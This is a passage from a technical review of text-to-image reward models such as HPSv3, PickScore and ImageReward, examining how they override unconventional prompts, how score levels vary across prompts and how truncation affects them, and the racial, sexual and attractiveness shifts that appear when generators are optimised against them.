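| Distorted picture | −2.07 | 8.04 |
| Gap | −12.4 | −4.1 |

Under the plain prompt, the distorted picture scores 12.4 points lower than the conventional one. Asking for distortion narrows the gap by 8.3 points, so HPSv3 clearly responds to the request. It still wrongly scores the conventional picture higher, because its general preference for that picture is also about 8.3 points. For a scorer to choose correctly under both prompts, the request has to shift the gap by more than twice the scorer's general preference for either picture.

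The same pattern appears in the first 16 pairs of the dataset, excluding one for which the generator returned a solid blue image. On average, HPSv3 scores the conventional picture 9.7 points higher under the plain prompt and 2.4 points higher under the prompt that asks for something else. The second prompt shifted the scores toward the requested picture in all 15 pairs, but HPSv3 scored that picture higher in only two. These pairs are a small sample from one generator, Nano Banana, but the 9.7-point average is close to the 9.4 that Guo and colleagues report for that generator.

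Crossed scoring is older than these reward models. *Winoground* (2022) used sets of two images and two captions to test whether models connect words with pictures correctly. Its image score counts a set as correct only if the right image scores higher under both captions. Its text score requires the right caption to score higher for both images, and its group score requires all four comparisons to be correct. Random scoring would pass 1/4 of sets on the image score, 1/4 on the text score, and 1/6 on the group score, according to *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022). *BiVLC* (2024) adopts the same measures because they discourage solutions that ignore one of the inputs.

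The image score suits human preference models better because their scores are only comparable under the same prompt. By this measure, HPSv3 passes 2 of the 15 pairs above, or 13%, below the 25% expected by chance.

### Scorers tested on unconventional prompts

Guo and colleagues started with 300 COCO captions and 12 aesthetic dimensions, including clarity, lighting, colour, realism and emotion. The dimensions came from VisionReward, a dataset of detailed picture ratings. For each caption, they picked two to four dimensions at random, and a vision-language model wrote a prompt asking for the qualities that VisionReward's guidelines describe as bad. Generators then made one picture from the plain caption and one from the new prompt.

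The vision-language model also judged which picture in each pair better fit the new prompt. After removing ties, the researchers measured how often each scorer gave that picture the higher score under that prompt.

| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS (original version) | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

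Accuracy fell with each later HPS version tested, and HPSv3 scored below chance. PickScore was much more accurate, so training on human preferences doesn't always lower accuracy this much.

CLIP and BLIP are useful baselines because they are fairly small models without preference training. Their results make it unlikely that the prompts were too complicated for a small model or that the requested qualities weren't visible in the pictures. The results also suggest that preference training caused some of the errors. However, CLIP and BLIP are not exact controls for every scorer, because the test used CLIP-L, which is not the backbone of PickScore, HPSv2.1 or HPSv3.

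A scorer could also achieve high accuracy without using the prompt. For most of the scorers, the published accuracy and F1 score together imply that the requested picture was the right answer in about 90% of pairs or more, so a scorer that always favoured the uglier picture would do very well. CLIP and BLIP had no obvious reason to learn this preference, but only their scores under the plain prompt could rule it out, and the accuracy measure uses just two of the four scores in the crossed design.

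The labels are also imperfect. In a check with 18 people and 40 items, the vision-language model's answers matched the human answers 92.3% of the time once ties were removed. If 7.7% of all labels were wrong and every error had counted against HPSv3, correcting them would raise its accuracy only to 45.8%. In one such error, the dataset labels the solid blue image a better match than a normal picture for a prompt about a boy swinging a bat, so HPSv3's much lower score for the blue image (−8.00 against 12.47) would count as a mistake.

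The two pictures in each pair are separate generations, so they may differ in more than style. In the crossed design, a difference that affects the score equally under both prompts changes the measured general preference but not the measured response to the prompt. The results are therefore better evidence that HPSv3 overrides requests than that it penalizes any particular style. Each prompt also changed several qualities at once. Blurring or darkening one picture by formula, then scoring both versions with and without a request for that effect, would show which qualities affect the score.

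### What the generators drew

Guo and colleagues also tested whether generators would make the unattractive pictures. For each generator, they calculated how much lower the requested picture scored than the conventional one under the plain prompt. A larger drop means a bigger departure from conventional taste. They measured the drop with HPSv3 and with a separate judge model, which rated the chosen dimensions without seeing the prompt.

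| Generator | Change in HPSv3 score | Change in judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | −3.2 | −1.09 |
| DanceFlux (FLUX.1-dev trained with HPSv2.1 and CLIP) | −1.1 | −0.67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | −5.2 | −1.31 |
| The same, trained with PickScore | −2.8 | −1.12 |
| The same, trained on a prompt-following test | −4.9 | −1.26 |
| Nano Banana | −9.4 | −3.26 |

Training with a human preference model reduced the departure on both measures, while training for prompt following made little difference. The size of the reduction is less certain, because PickScore training cut the drop in HPSv3 scores by 46% but the drop in the judge's rating by only 14%. HPSv3 may give higher scores to the finish that PickScore training adds, even when the picture has the requested flaws. For DanceFlux, the reduction was substantial on both measures (65% and 38%), and in about 64% of cases the picture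 it made for the unusual prompt fitted that prompt no better than its conventional picture did.

A related test used prompts for social criticism, such as an anti-war scene or a child in a mask beside a polluted river. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared pictures by DanceFlux and Flux Krea, another generator in the FLUX family. They found that DanceFlux's pictures were more polished and weaker as criticism, yet HPSv3 scored them higher in all 20 pairs. The comparison can't separate the effect of the weaker criticism from the effect of the polish. DanceFlux's pictures might also have scored higher on any subject, because it was trained on HPSv2.1, an earlier model in the same series as HPSv3.

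### Happy faces and negative emotions

To test emotion more directly, Guo and colleagues edited happy faces to look angry, fearful or sad. They then scored the happy and edited versions under a prompt that asked for the negative emotion. The table shows how often each scorer gave the requested face the higher score.

| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
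| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the happy face higher 81% of the time. BLIP's high accuracy suggests that the requested emotion was usually visible, though less reliably for fear.

Each pair shows the same person, so these pairs are closer to true counterfactual pairs than the separately generated images above. The main problem is that the happy face was always the unedited one, so damage from the editing tool could explain some of HPSv3's lower scores for the other faces. BLIP's results don't rule this out, because BLIP may detect the emotion while being much less sensitive to the damage.

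For one face, HPSv3 gave 14.60 to the happy version, 12.80 to the sad one, 11.40 to the angry one and 10.60 to the fearful one. If an edit meant to leave the happy face unchanged scored 13.60, the editing tool would account for 1.00 of the 3.20 points between the happy and angry versions.

A no-change edit can understate the damage from editing, so a stronger control would also run the test in reverse, editing angry, fearful and sad faces to look happy. If HPSv3 still scored the happy faces higher when the prompt asked for anger, damage from editing couldn't explain the result, unless the tool improved the faces it edited. Adding a prompt for a happy face would complete the crossed design and show how much HPSv3 responds to the emotion named in the prompt.

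### Real photographs and paintings

Testing with real photographs avoids relying on a generator to make the unconventional picture. Guo and colleagues used 2,928 photographs, including some with painterly blur and ghostly shapes. On average, HPSv3 scored clean pictures that didn't fit the request 5.90 points higher than the photographs that did. This gap is large, about twice the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores for Nano Banana's conventional pictures (2.98).

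The gap is weaker evidence about style than its size suggests, because it is hard to keep the content of such photographs fixed. A clean picture generated from a description would probably show a different scene, and a cleaned-up copy of the photograph would include the editing tool's own improvements. Even a perfect editor could not make ghostly horses sharp and solid without changing what the photograph shows.

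The conference poster attributes scores from −6.37 to −8.64 for four of these photographs to ImageReward. The scores probably came from HPSv3 instead, since ImageReward gave even the solid blue image about −2.2.

Famous paintings also scored low. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, compared with an average of 12.1 for Nano Banana's conventional pictures. The Matisse scored low even though the prompt asked for Fauvism, a movement known for unnatural colour. Guo and colleagues trace the movement to this painting. They also scored about 10,000 artworks from LAPIS, a dataset covering many styles and genres. Some reward models ranked these below pictures from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

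None of these paintings has a matched conventional version, and most of the scorers were trained on few paintings. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but argue that the low scores still matter because generators imitate historical styles and a developer may use the same scorer to judge the results. That is a good reason to worry about using the scores, but it doesn't show that the scorers penalise abstraction or unnatural colour as such. A better test would render the same scene as a photograph, an illustration and a Fauvist painting, then score every version under a prompt for each style.

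### Whether a general taste is a defect

One defence of these scorers is that most people want attractive pictures, so developers can reasonably make attractive pictures the default. Someone who asks for "a dog on a beach" probably doesn't want a blurred dog with warped legs. On this view, many of the requested qualities are also technical flaws that a reward model should penalise.

Guo and colleagues reply that only lack of clarity could count as a technical flaw, and that even blur can express emotion or movement. This goes too far, because warped limbs, which the snowboard prompt requests, are a common generator fault that a scorer should penalise when nobody asked for them. Guo and colleagues' argument about control is stronger. An image editor that would not blur a photograph because most people prefer sharp ones would be absurd, and majority preference is a poor reason to override a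 user's explicit request.

The crossed design shows that the two positions are compatible, because a default taste affects the gap under the plain prompt, while overriding a request affects the gap under the unusual one. In one pair about a cyclist on a brick road, HPSv3 put the conventional picture 13.0 points ahead under the plain prompt and the hazy picture 1.1 points ahead when the prompt asked for haze. A scorer that did this reliably would satisfy most people on both sides. HPSv3's failures are therefore hard to defend as a sensible default, especially since its annotators were told to consider how well each picture matched its prompt.

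A developer could instead leave prompt following to a separate scorer, as *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* does. Its preference reward covers general visual quality and doesn't explicitly check the prompt, while other rewards check for requested content and unwanted additions. This division is reasonable, but the result depends on the balance between the rewards. CLIP identified the requested picture 91.3% of the time in the accuracy test, but DanceFlux, which was trained with both CLIP and HPSv2.1, still departed least from conventional taste among the ten generators.

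Another dispute is over whose taste should be the default. Taylor and colleagues argue that aesthetic judgments depend on personal taste and cultural values, and they call for more pluralistic evaluation. Guo and colleagues cite the developers of Flux Krea, who argue that averaging many people's preferences produces a compromise that satisfies nobody. These objections apply to any single general taste, so a scorer that followed every explicit request would only partly answer them, because most prompts leave the style open and still need a default.

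*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* raises the more ambitious objection that a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have scored Édouard Manet's *Olympia* below the academic average, and that rewarding present taste suppresses the work from which new artistic movements come. The example is a fair warning against treating a score as a measure of artistic worth. It is less useful for designing a scorer, because most pictures that people dislike don't start a movement, and a low score can't identify the few that will.

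## Holding the image fixed and changing the prompt

A tester can also keep the image fixed and change only the prompt, which avoids damage from editing tools. But the image's scores under two prompts aren't directly comparable, because pairwise training doesn't calibrate scores across prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Example, starting from "a dog on a beach" | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "a beach with a dog on it" | Sensitivity to wording |
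| Style words | "a dog on a beach, artstation, 8k" | Response to words that ask for a look |
| Neutral padding | "a dog on a beach, which is what this picture shows" | Response to length |
| True detail | "a dog on a beach, carrying a red ball" | Use of extra information |
| Truncation | "a dog" | How much of the prompt affects the score |
| Empty prompt | no words at all | The score when nobody has asked for anything |

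Style words were more common in some scorers' training prompts than in others'. Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT to remove most of them from HPSv2's training prompts, which cut the average length from 25.9 words to 16.7 and the share of prompts containing "artstation" from 21.9% to 3.1%. ImageReward's prompts also came from DiffusionDB, but without this cleaning. If the two scorers respond differently to "artstation", the reason may simply be that the word was rare in HPSv2's training prompts.

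### Score levels between prompts

Take any reward model r and add an amount c(p) that depends on the prompt but not on the picture:

r′(x, p) = r(x, p) + c(p).

For two pictures A and B with the same prompt,

r′(A, p) − r′(B, p) = r(A, p) + c(p) − r(B, p) − c(p) = r(A, p) − r(B, p).

The pairwise training rule uses only this difference, so r and r′ predict the same choices and have the same training loss. The constant could be 0 for "a cat" and 5 for "a dog", and no amount of this kind of preference data would reveal the problem. However, *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out that developers often train image reward models on pairs and then use them to score pictures one at a time.

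The levels aren't arbitrary in practice. PickScore and HPSv2 started from a CLIP model, and CLIP's original training constrains its scores across prompts because it compared each image with many texts. Preference training can then shift those levels without affecting the loss. ImageReward's code applies the same shift for every prompt, so the shift doesn't remove c(p).

Whether the constant matters depends on how the developer or tester uses the scores.

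| Use of the scores | Can c(p) change the result? |
|---|---|
| Ranking pictures made for one prompt, or picking the best of N | No |
| Comparing two generators' averages over the same prompts | No |
| Comparing averages over different prompts, or the same prompts in different proportions | Yes |
| Keeping every picture above a fixed score | Yes |
| Training on each score minus the average for its prompt | No |
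| Comparing one picture's scores under two prompts | Yes |

Filtering is the easiest case to get wrong. Suppose three pictures of a cat score 6, 5 and 4, and three pictures of an astronaut riding a snail score 4, 3 and 2. A threshold of 4.5 keeps two cat pictures and no astronaut pictures. If people would have found the two sets equally good, the filter has removed an unusual subject because of a per-prompt constant that training never determined. Keeping the highest-scoring picture for each prompt avoids this, but it keeps a bad picture whenever all the pictures for a prompt are bad.

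Subtracting the prompt's average score during training removes the constant c(p), because the average also includes it. The constant does affect some other training methods, such as the one Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, which passes the score through a function φ before calculating the loss. The size of each training step depends on the slope of φ at that score, so unless φ is a straight line, adding c(p) gives some prompts more weight than others.

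Standardising the scores over a whole dataset doesn't help either, because variation in c(p) increases the standard deviation and so shrinks every standardised effect.

### How much scores differ between prompts

Unequal prompt sets can reverse a ranking. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, Stable Diffusion 2.0 had a higher average HPSv2 score than version 1.4 in each of four styles (scores multiplied by 100):

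| Generator | Animation | Concept art | Painting | Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 27.26 | 26.61 | 26.66 | 27.27 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 27.48 | 26.89 | 26.86 | 27.46 |

Testing version 1.4 only on animation and photo prompts would give an average of 27.27, while testing version 2.0 on all four styles would give 27.17. Version 1.4 would then seem better, although it is the worse generator. Wu and colleagues avoid this by reporting each style separately.

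PickScore also varies greatly between prompts. In *Naïve PAINE*, Kim, Thai and colleagues (2026) generated 20 pictures for each of 50 prompts with several generators. They found that the prompt influenced the range of scores more than the choice of generator did, and concluded that some prompts are harder to draw than others. That is plausible, but differences in c(p) would also make the pictures for some prompts score lower, even if they were just as good.

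The constant can't explain all of the variation, because it would shift every generator's average for a prompt by the same amount. Kim and colleagues found that the prompts that scored high with one generator only loosely matched those that scored high with another. ImageReward's published averages show something similar. DALL-E 2 averaged 0.21 on real users' prompts and 0.54 on COCO captions, while Openjourney, a version of Stable Diffusion, averaged 0.26 on the users' prompts and −0.05 on the captions. Image resolution also differed between the two tests, so prompts may not be the only cause.

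The uncertainty matters for one use that Kim and colleagues propose. Their tool predicts a prompt's average score before any picture exists, so that users can reword the prompt until the prediction improves. The rewording may only raise the constant. Asking people to rate pictures from both prompts on an absolute scale would show whether the pictures had improved.

Research on text suggests that score levels can still help identify prompts with better answers. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models to select the top 30% of answers from a pool covering 378 prompts. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. This left the ranking within each prompt unchanged but lowered the average helpfulness of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a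 scale from 0 to 4.

They also trained small models to match each prompt's average human rating. This raised the helpfulness of the selected answers by about 0.1 points compared with models trained without that target. The same approach might work for images, but it would require absolute ratings as well as choices between pairs. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment on image reward models.

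### Separating length from information

A longer prompt usually contains more information, so comparing short prompts with long ones mixes the effect of length with the effect of information. The tester can separate them by using two pictures and several prompts of the same length. For example, picture X might show a dog with a red ball near some boats, and picture Y might show a dog with a blue kite near some towers.

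| Prompt | Words | Score of X | Score of Y | X − Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog on a beach" | 5 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| "a dog on a beach, which is what anyone looking at this particular picture would see" | 16 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| "a dog on a beach, carrying a red ball past two small wooden boats at sunset" | 16 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| "a dog on a beach, chasing a blue kite past three tall stone towers at noon" | 16 | 4.0 | 4.7 | −0.7 |

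Padding the prompt lowers both pictures' scores by 0.6 and leaves the gap between them at 0.1, so length alone doesn't affect the choice. Detail that fits X widens the gap to 0.8, and detail that fits Y reverses it. A tester who looked only at X would see its score fall from 5.0 to 4.9 when the prompt describes it in more detail, and might wrongly conclude that the scorer penalises detailed prompts. The constant cancels out of the gap in every row, as it does in the crossed design for style.

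If padding shrinks the gap instead, the extra words are weakening the scorer's response to the rest of the prompt. The tester should try several kinds of padding, since one odd phrase could have its own effect. The tester should also try padding both before and after the description, because a scorer with a short text limit will ignore the end of a long prompt.

Paraphrases provide a noise floor for these comparisons. If rewording "a dog on a beach" without changing its meaning moves the gap by 0.2 on average, a shift of 0.1 after adding detail means little.

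*A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* (2023) provides material for such a probe. Its photographs come with human-written descriptions averaging 1,111 words, language-model summaries short enough for CLIP, and altered versions of the summaries that no longer fit the picture. A tester can use the summaries as true detail and the altered versions as false detail, after checking that their lengths match.

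### Token limits and cut-off text

CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), two of which mark the start and end of the text. *FineLIP* (2025) explains that this limit exists because CLIP learned a separate vector for each position in the text and has none past the 77th. The long photograph descriptions average about 1.15 CLIP tokens per word, so the limit is roughly 65 words of ordinary prose. Prompts full of names and unusual style words reach the limit in fewer words.

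CLIP may barely use the later part of that space. *Long-CLIP* (2024) gradually lengthened captions and measured how often CLIP matched them to the right picture. Accuracy improved only slowly after 20 tokens, so the paper puts the effective limit at about 20. PickScore and HPSv2 might use more of the prompt, since their preference training included many longer prompts, but that would need a separate test.

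ImageReward has a tighter limit. Its scoring code (Xu, 2023, *ImageReward.py*) cuts the prompt without warning at 35 tokens, including the start and end markers, or somewhat under 30 words. The uncleaned DiffusionDB prompts in Wu and colleagues' sample averaged 25.9 words, so many prompts of the kind ImageReward was trained on probably reach the limit.

Probe results can be misleading when a prompt is cut off at the scorer's length limit. Detail added after the limit has no effect, which might look as if the scorer ignores detail. Padding at the start can push the real description past the limit, which might look like a penalty for length. A simple check is to change the last word of the prompt, say from "red" to "blue". If the score is identical to the last decimal place for several pictures, the word probably never reached the model.

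The same problem can affect comparisons between scorers. *DyCoRM* (2026) tested whether reward models could judge pictures by a stated criterion, such as one aspect of quality. The older scorers have no separate input for a criterion, so the researchers added "Critical Considerations:" and the criterion to the end of the prompt. When the original prompt is 30 words long, ImageReward receives little or none of the added text. Putting the criterion first would be fairer, as long as the prompt still fits.

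Researchers have extended CLIP's limit to 248 tokens by keeping the first 20 position vectors and stretching the other 57 into 228. The extended model then needs further training on long captions. *β-CLIP* (2025) cites evidence that this training improves matching for long texts but worsens it for short ones. A developer who put an extended encoder into PickScore would also have to repeat the preference training.

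Vision-language backbones largely remove the limit on prompt length. HPSv3 uses a language model that accepts thousands of tokens, although the settings in the scoring code are still worth checking. *Arena-T2I Hard* says HPSv3 is a stronger general measure of preference because of both this larger backbone and broader annotation guidelines. But the score may not reflect the whole prompt even when the model receives it. HPSv3 was much less accurate than CLIP when prompts asked for deliberately unattractive pictures.

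### Accuracy on very long prompts

*TIT-Score* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces LPG-Bench, a test built from 200 very long prompts, averaging over 250 words. Thirteen generators each made one picture per prompt. Fifteen annotators compared pairs of pictures made from the same prompt and chose the one that followed it better, which gave 12,832 pairs after removing ties. The table shows how often each scorer agreed with the annotators.

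| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MPS | 47.8% |
| CLIPScore | 48.5% |
| HPSv2.1 | 49.3% |
| PickScore | 49.4% |
| ImageReward | 50.8% |
| VQAScore | 58.2% |
| LMM4LMM, a vision-language model trained to judge pictures | 59.2% |
| TIT-Score-LLM, Wang and colleagues' best method | 66.5% |

The first five scorers did about as well as chance. Both pictures in a pair share a prompt, so differences in c(p) can't explain this result.

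Wang and colleagues blame the loss of information when a model compresses a long text into one vector, but truncation may explain much of the effect. A 250-word prompt has nearly 290 tokens at the rate given above, so a CLIP-based scorer would receive about the first quarter of it and ImageReward about the first ninth. If two pictures differ mainly in details from the rest of the prompt, these scorers have little basis for choosing between them.

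The results don't establish that length is the only cause, or even the main one. LPG-Bench's annotators judged only how well each picture followed the prompt, whereas human preference models also learned from judgments of beauty and image quality. HPSv2's annotators were told to prefer a more attractive, higher-fidelity picture over one that matched the prompt better. Most of the generators are also much newer than the pictures these scorers learned from.

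To help separate the explanations, the tester could summarise each prompt in 25 words and score the same pairs of pictures again against the same human choices. If PickScore's accuracy rose well above 50%, cut-off or compressed text would be a likely explanation. If it stayed near 50%, the different criterion or the newer pictures would be more likely, provided the summaries kept the details that distinguish the pictures.

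Wang and colleagues' own method uses a vision-language model to describe the picture, and a language model then judges how closely the description matches the prompt. This avoids comparing a long text directly with a picture and works better on LPG-Bench, but the score also depends on which details the vision-language model includes.

### Short prompts and detailed pictures

The opposite mismatch occurs when a short prompt accompanies a detailed picture. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that CLIP and the preference models built on CLIP or BLIP unfairly penalise such pictures. They divide the information in an image v into the part it shares with the text t and the rest:

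I(v) = I(v; t) + I(v|t).

They then describe the CLIP score as

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v)).

Suppose the prompt contains 10 units of information, and the image contains 9 of them plus 10 units of other detail. The formula gives 9 / √(10 × 19) = 0.65. If the image instead contains all 10 units from the prompt plus 30 units of other detail, the formula gives 10 / √(10 × 40) = 0.50. The second image follows the prompt better but gets a lower score.

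The first equation is a standard identity, but the second is a heuristic. Ba and colleagues don't derive it from the cosine similarity that CLIP calculates. The formula gives zero when the image and text share no information, while CLIP often gives unrelated pairs a similarity well above zero. The formula also describes ImageReward poorly, since ImageReward doesn't use cosine similarity.

A fixed-image probe can test a prediction of the heuristic. When the picture contains everything in the prompt, the formula reduces to √(I(t) / I(v)), so adding true detail to the prompt should raise the score of the same picture, while neutral padding should leave it unchanged.

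Ba and colleagues tested their claim by changing the picture instead. They started with pairs from PickScore's training data, each with one picture a user had chosen and one the user had rejected. Language models then added details and style words to 360,000 of the prompts, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made a new picture from each expanded prompt. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each scorer ranked the supposedly better picture first.

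| Scorer | Chosen picture over rejected one | New picture over chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 50.9% | 77.8% |

People supplied the right answers for the first column. For the second column, Ba and colleagues assumed that the new picture was always better, so its numbers measure agreement with that assumption, not with human choices. The new pictures also came from a newer generator and may differ from the old ones in much more than the amount of detail, including sharpness and composition.

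Even on these terms, the results only partly support the claim. CLIP and ImageReward were less accurate on the new pictures, but HPSv2 and PickScore were slightly more accurate, and both usually scored the new picture higher. The two reward models that Ba and colleagues trained reached 100% in the second column. That probably means the two sources of pictures are easy to tell apart, since the models learned from examples labelled under the same assumption.

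A second comparison used the same generator for both pictures. The appendix to *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* reports average scores for pictures made from 800 short prompts and from expanded versions of them. For all six generators, pictures made from the expanded prompts scored lower on average on CLIP, ImageReward, HPS and PickScore, and higher on the aesthetic predictor.

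The drops were small for the human preference models. PickScore's average fell by 0.02 to 0.29 points. A gap of 0.02 corresponds to a 50.5% chance that people would choose the picture from the short prompt, and a gap of 0.29 to a 57% chance.

Ba and colleagues attribute the drops to extra detail. They checked that the expanded prompts kept the original subject, but a generator given a longer prompt may still leave out part of that subject. The largest drops for ImageReward and PickScore came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the six generators. This fits better with a weak generator losing some of the original content than with it adding more detail than the newer ones did. Asking people which picture better matched the short prompt would help distinguish the two explanations.

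### Captions in the attractiveness probe

Mannering and colleagues scored their attractiveness edits with four kinds of caption: an empty one, the constant "a photo of a face", a template naming the edited attribute, and one that the language model Gemma 4 wrote for each image. The correlation persisted with all four kinds for PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3. Gemma's captions tended to weaken the correlation compared with the constant caption, and they removed it for ImageReward.

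One explanation is that a specific caption makes the score depend more on whether the picture matches the caption's details and less on a general preference for attractive faces. But the constant c(p) could also weaken the correlation. If each edited version of a face has its own caption, c(p) varies from picture to picture and adds noise to the scores. If this noise increased the variance of PickScore's scores by half, the correlation would drop from 0.64 to 0.64 / √1.5 = 0.52, even with no change in how attractiveness affects the score.

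Template captions have a more serious problem if the wording changes with the direction of the edit, as in Mannering and colleagues' example of "a man's face" and "a woman's face". If the scorer rates any picture higher with the caption "attractive" than with "unattractive", the correlation will rise even if the scorer doesn't respond to the face. The empty and constant captions avoid both problems because every picture has the same text.

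A better test of specific captions would be to write one caption for the unedited portrait and use it for all the edited versions. The caption could describe the background, clothing and pose, but not the face. If the effect of attractiveness, measured in score points, still shrank, noise from changing captions couldn't be the reason.

A neutral prompt should be the same for every version of a picture and equally true of all of them. "A photo of a face" suits an edit to attractiveness, but "a beautiful portrait" doesn't, because it refers to the factor being tested. Words associated with the factor can also be a problem. "A fashion model" may raise the scores of young and attractive faces without mentioning either quality.

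The prompt should also be short enough for every scorer in the comparison. Twenty tokens is a sensible limit because it is well below ImageReward's cut-off and within the range CLIP handles best. An empty prompt is useful as an extra condition but a poor main choice, because human preference models were trained on images paired with prompts and may behave oddly without one.

No prompt is perfectly neutral, so it is safer to use five or ten, such as "a photo of a face", "a portrait of a person" and "a close-up of someone's face". The tester should calculate the score difference under each prompt, then average the differences and report how much they vary. At least one prompt should describe the unchanged parts of the picture in some detail, because users often write more than "a photo of a face".

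## What happens when the score is optimised, and how it can be corrected

A probe measures how the score responds to a change the tester chose, but reward optimisation may raise the score through a different change. The experiments so far suggest that probes predict the broad direction of some effects, such as the shift towards attractive faces, but not their size or every side effect.

### Optimising the starting noise

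Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, proposed the version of noise optimisation that both audits of depicted people use. It generates a picture, scores it, calculates how the score would change with each number in the starting noise, and adjusts only the noise:

new ε = ε + η · ∇[K(ε) + λ · r(G(ε, p), p)].

Here ε is the noise, G is the generator, η is the step size, λ is the weight on the score, and ∇ gives the direction in which the bracketed sum rises fastest. The term K keeps the noise close to a typical length:

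K(ε) = (d − 1) · log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖² / 2,

where d is the number of values in the noise. K is largest when the length ‖ε‖ is √(d − 1), or about 128 for noise with 16,384 values. It doesn't restrict the noise's direction, so noise of normal length can still be unusual.

The method uses generators that make a picture in one step, because gradients often become unstable when they pass through many denoising steps. Optimising one picture takes 20 to 50 seconds, compared with 10 to 40 minutes for earlier methods.

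Eyring and colleagues try to keep the optimisation from exploiting a scorer's weaknesses by limiting the number of steps to about 50, capping the gradient and combining four scorers. The audits removed some of these safeguards. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran 100 steps with one scorer at a time, and Mannering and colleagues ran 20 steps with HPSv2.1 alone in their main test. Using one scorer makes it easier to trace an effect to its source, but the effects may be larger than in ordinary use.

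A negative λ reverses the reward, so the same procedure lowers the score. As a control, this tests whether changing the noise in any direction tends to turn non-White faces White. If it does, the shift should appear both when the score rises and when it falls.

### Shifts in apparent race

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested 15 occupations with prompts that didn't mention race or gender, such as a doctor working in a hospital. They first searched for starting noise that produced people of different races and genders from these prompts. They then optimised the noise and classified each person's apparent race before and after.

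On average across three generators, the classifier labelled 89.2% of initially non-White images as White after optimisation with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. The vast majority of images that started out White stayed White.

The starting noise, rather than the scorers, could explain this result. The researchers had tuned it to produce people whom the generators rarely draw for these prompts, so even a small change might bring back the usual White doctor. When the reward was reversed, most non-White images kept their original classification, which is evidence against this explanation. However, lowering a score may change a picture in quite different ways from raising it, so random steps of the same size would be a useful additional control.

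The race classifier is built on CLIP. It averages CLIP's image vectors for portraits of people who reported their own race and gender into eight reference vectors, then assigns each generated image to the closest one. Relying on CLIP is a particular problem when CLIP is also the scorer, because optimisation could exploit a weakness shared by the classifier and scorer. Generated scenes also differ from portraits in lighting and background, which could affect the match. Having people judge a sample of before-and-after pictures would show how many of the shifts are visible.

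Mannering and colleagues provide some independent support. They trained a face generator to raise PickScore and compared its faces with those it had produced from the same starting noise before training. Using a classifier trained on FairFace, a dataset of labelled faces, they found that the training often turned non-White faces White.

The probes predicted the results for HPS and ImageReward fairly well, since both had ranked White people highest. They predicted other results less well. PickScore had shown only small racial differences, but training with it changed apparent race. HPS and ImageReward had ranked Asian people lowest, but reversing their rewards led the classifier to label more non-Black images as Black. If lowering the score also darkened the pictures, the classifier might have classified some of that darkening as a change in race.

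### Sexualised content

In a separate test, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts that described a person in an everyday situation, such as eating a pizza or holding a book, and named the person's gender and often their race. They measured the change in the share of images that a classifier labelled as at least mildly sexual or otherwise unsafe for work.

PickScore produced the largest increase, averaging 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. It also increased exposed body skin, as a share of the visible person (including clothes and hair), 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male subjects.

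The first measure could exaggerate the gender gap if the classifier flags women's bodies more readily than men's, a risk the researchers acknowledge. The skin measure doesn't depend on that judgment, so the agreement between the two makes the result more convincing.

The probes of race, gender and facial attributes couldn't have predicted this effect because none of them changed how much the clothing covered. Editing only the clothing, using a mask, would show whether PickScore rises with exposed skin. PickScore's training data is a plausible source of the effect, since an earlier audit found child sexual abuse material in it. Checking how often users chose the more revealing picture would test that explanation.

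### Attractive faces for an unattractive prompt

Mannering and colleagues gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimised 5,000 images from each with HPSv2.1. For PixArt-α, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348.

With a learned factor of about 100, this gain in score corresponds to a predicted probability above 99% that people would choose the optimised picture. Such a high probability is hard to defend when the prompt asks for an unattractive face, but it is consistent with the strong correlation between HPSv2.1 scores and attractiveness in the edited portraits.

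The attractiveness predictor was trained on labelled photographs and agreed with the labels on 81% of validation cases. It may be less accurate on generated faces, but small errors are unlikely to explain a rise of 0.72. Repeating the experiment with CLIP as the scorer would show whether optimisation can preserve the requested unattractiveness when the scorer has no preference training.

Changing the generator's weights had a similar effect. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a face generator with PickScore, each for three passes through the training data. Predicted attractiveness trended upwards in both. Its range also narrowed, partly because many faces were approaching the top of the scale.

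### Why the gender shifts differ

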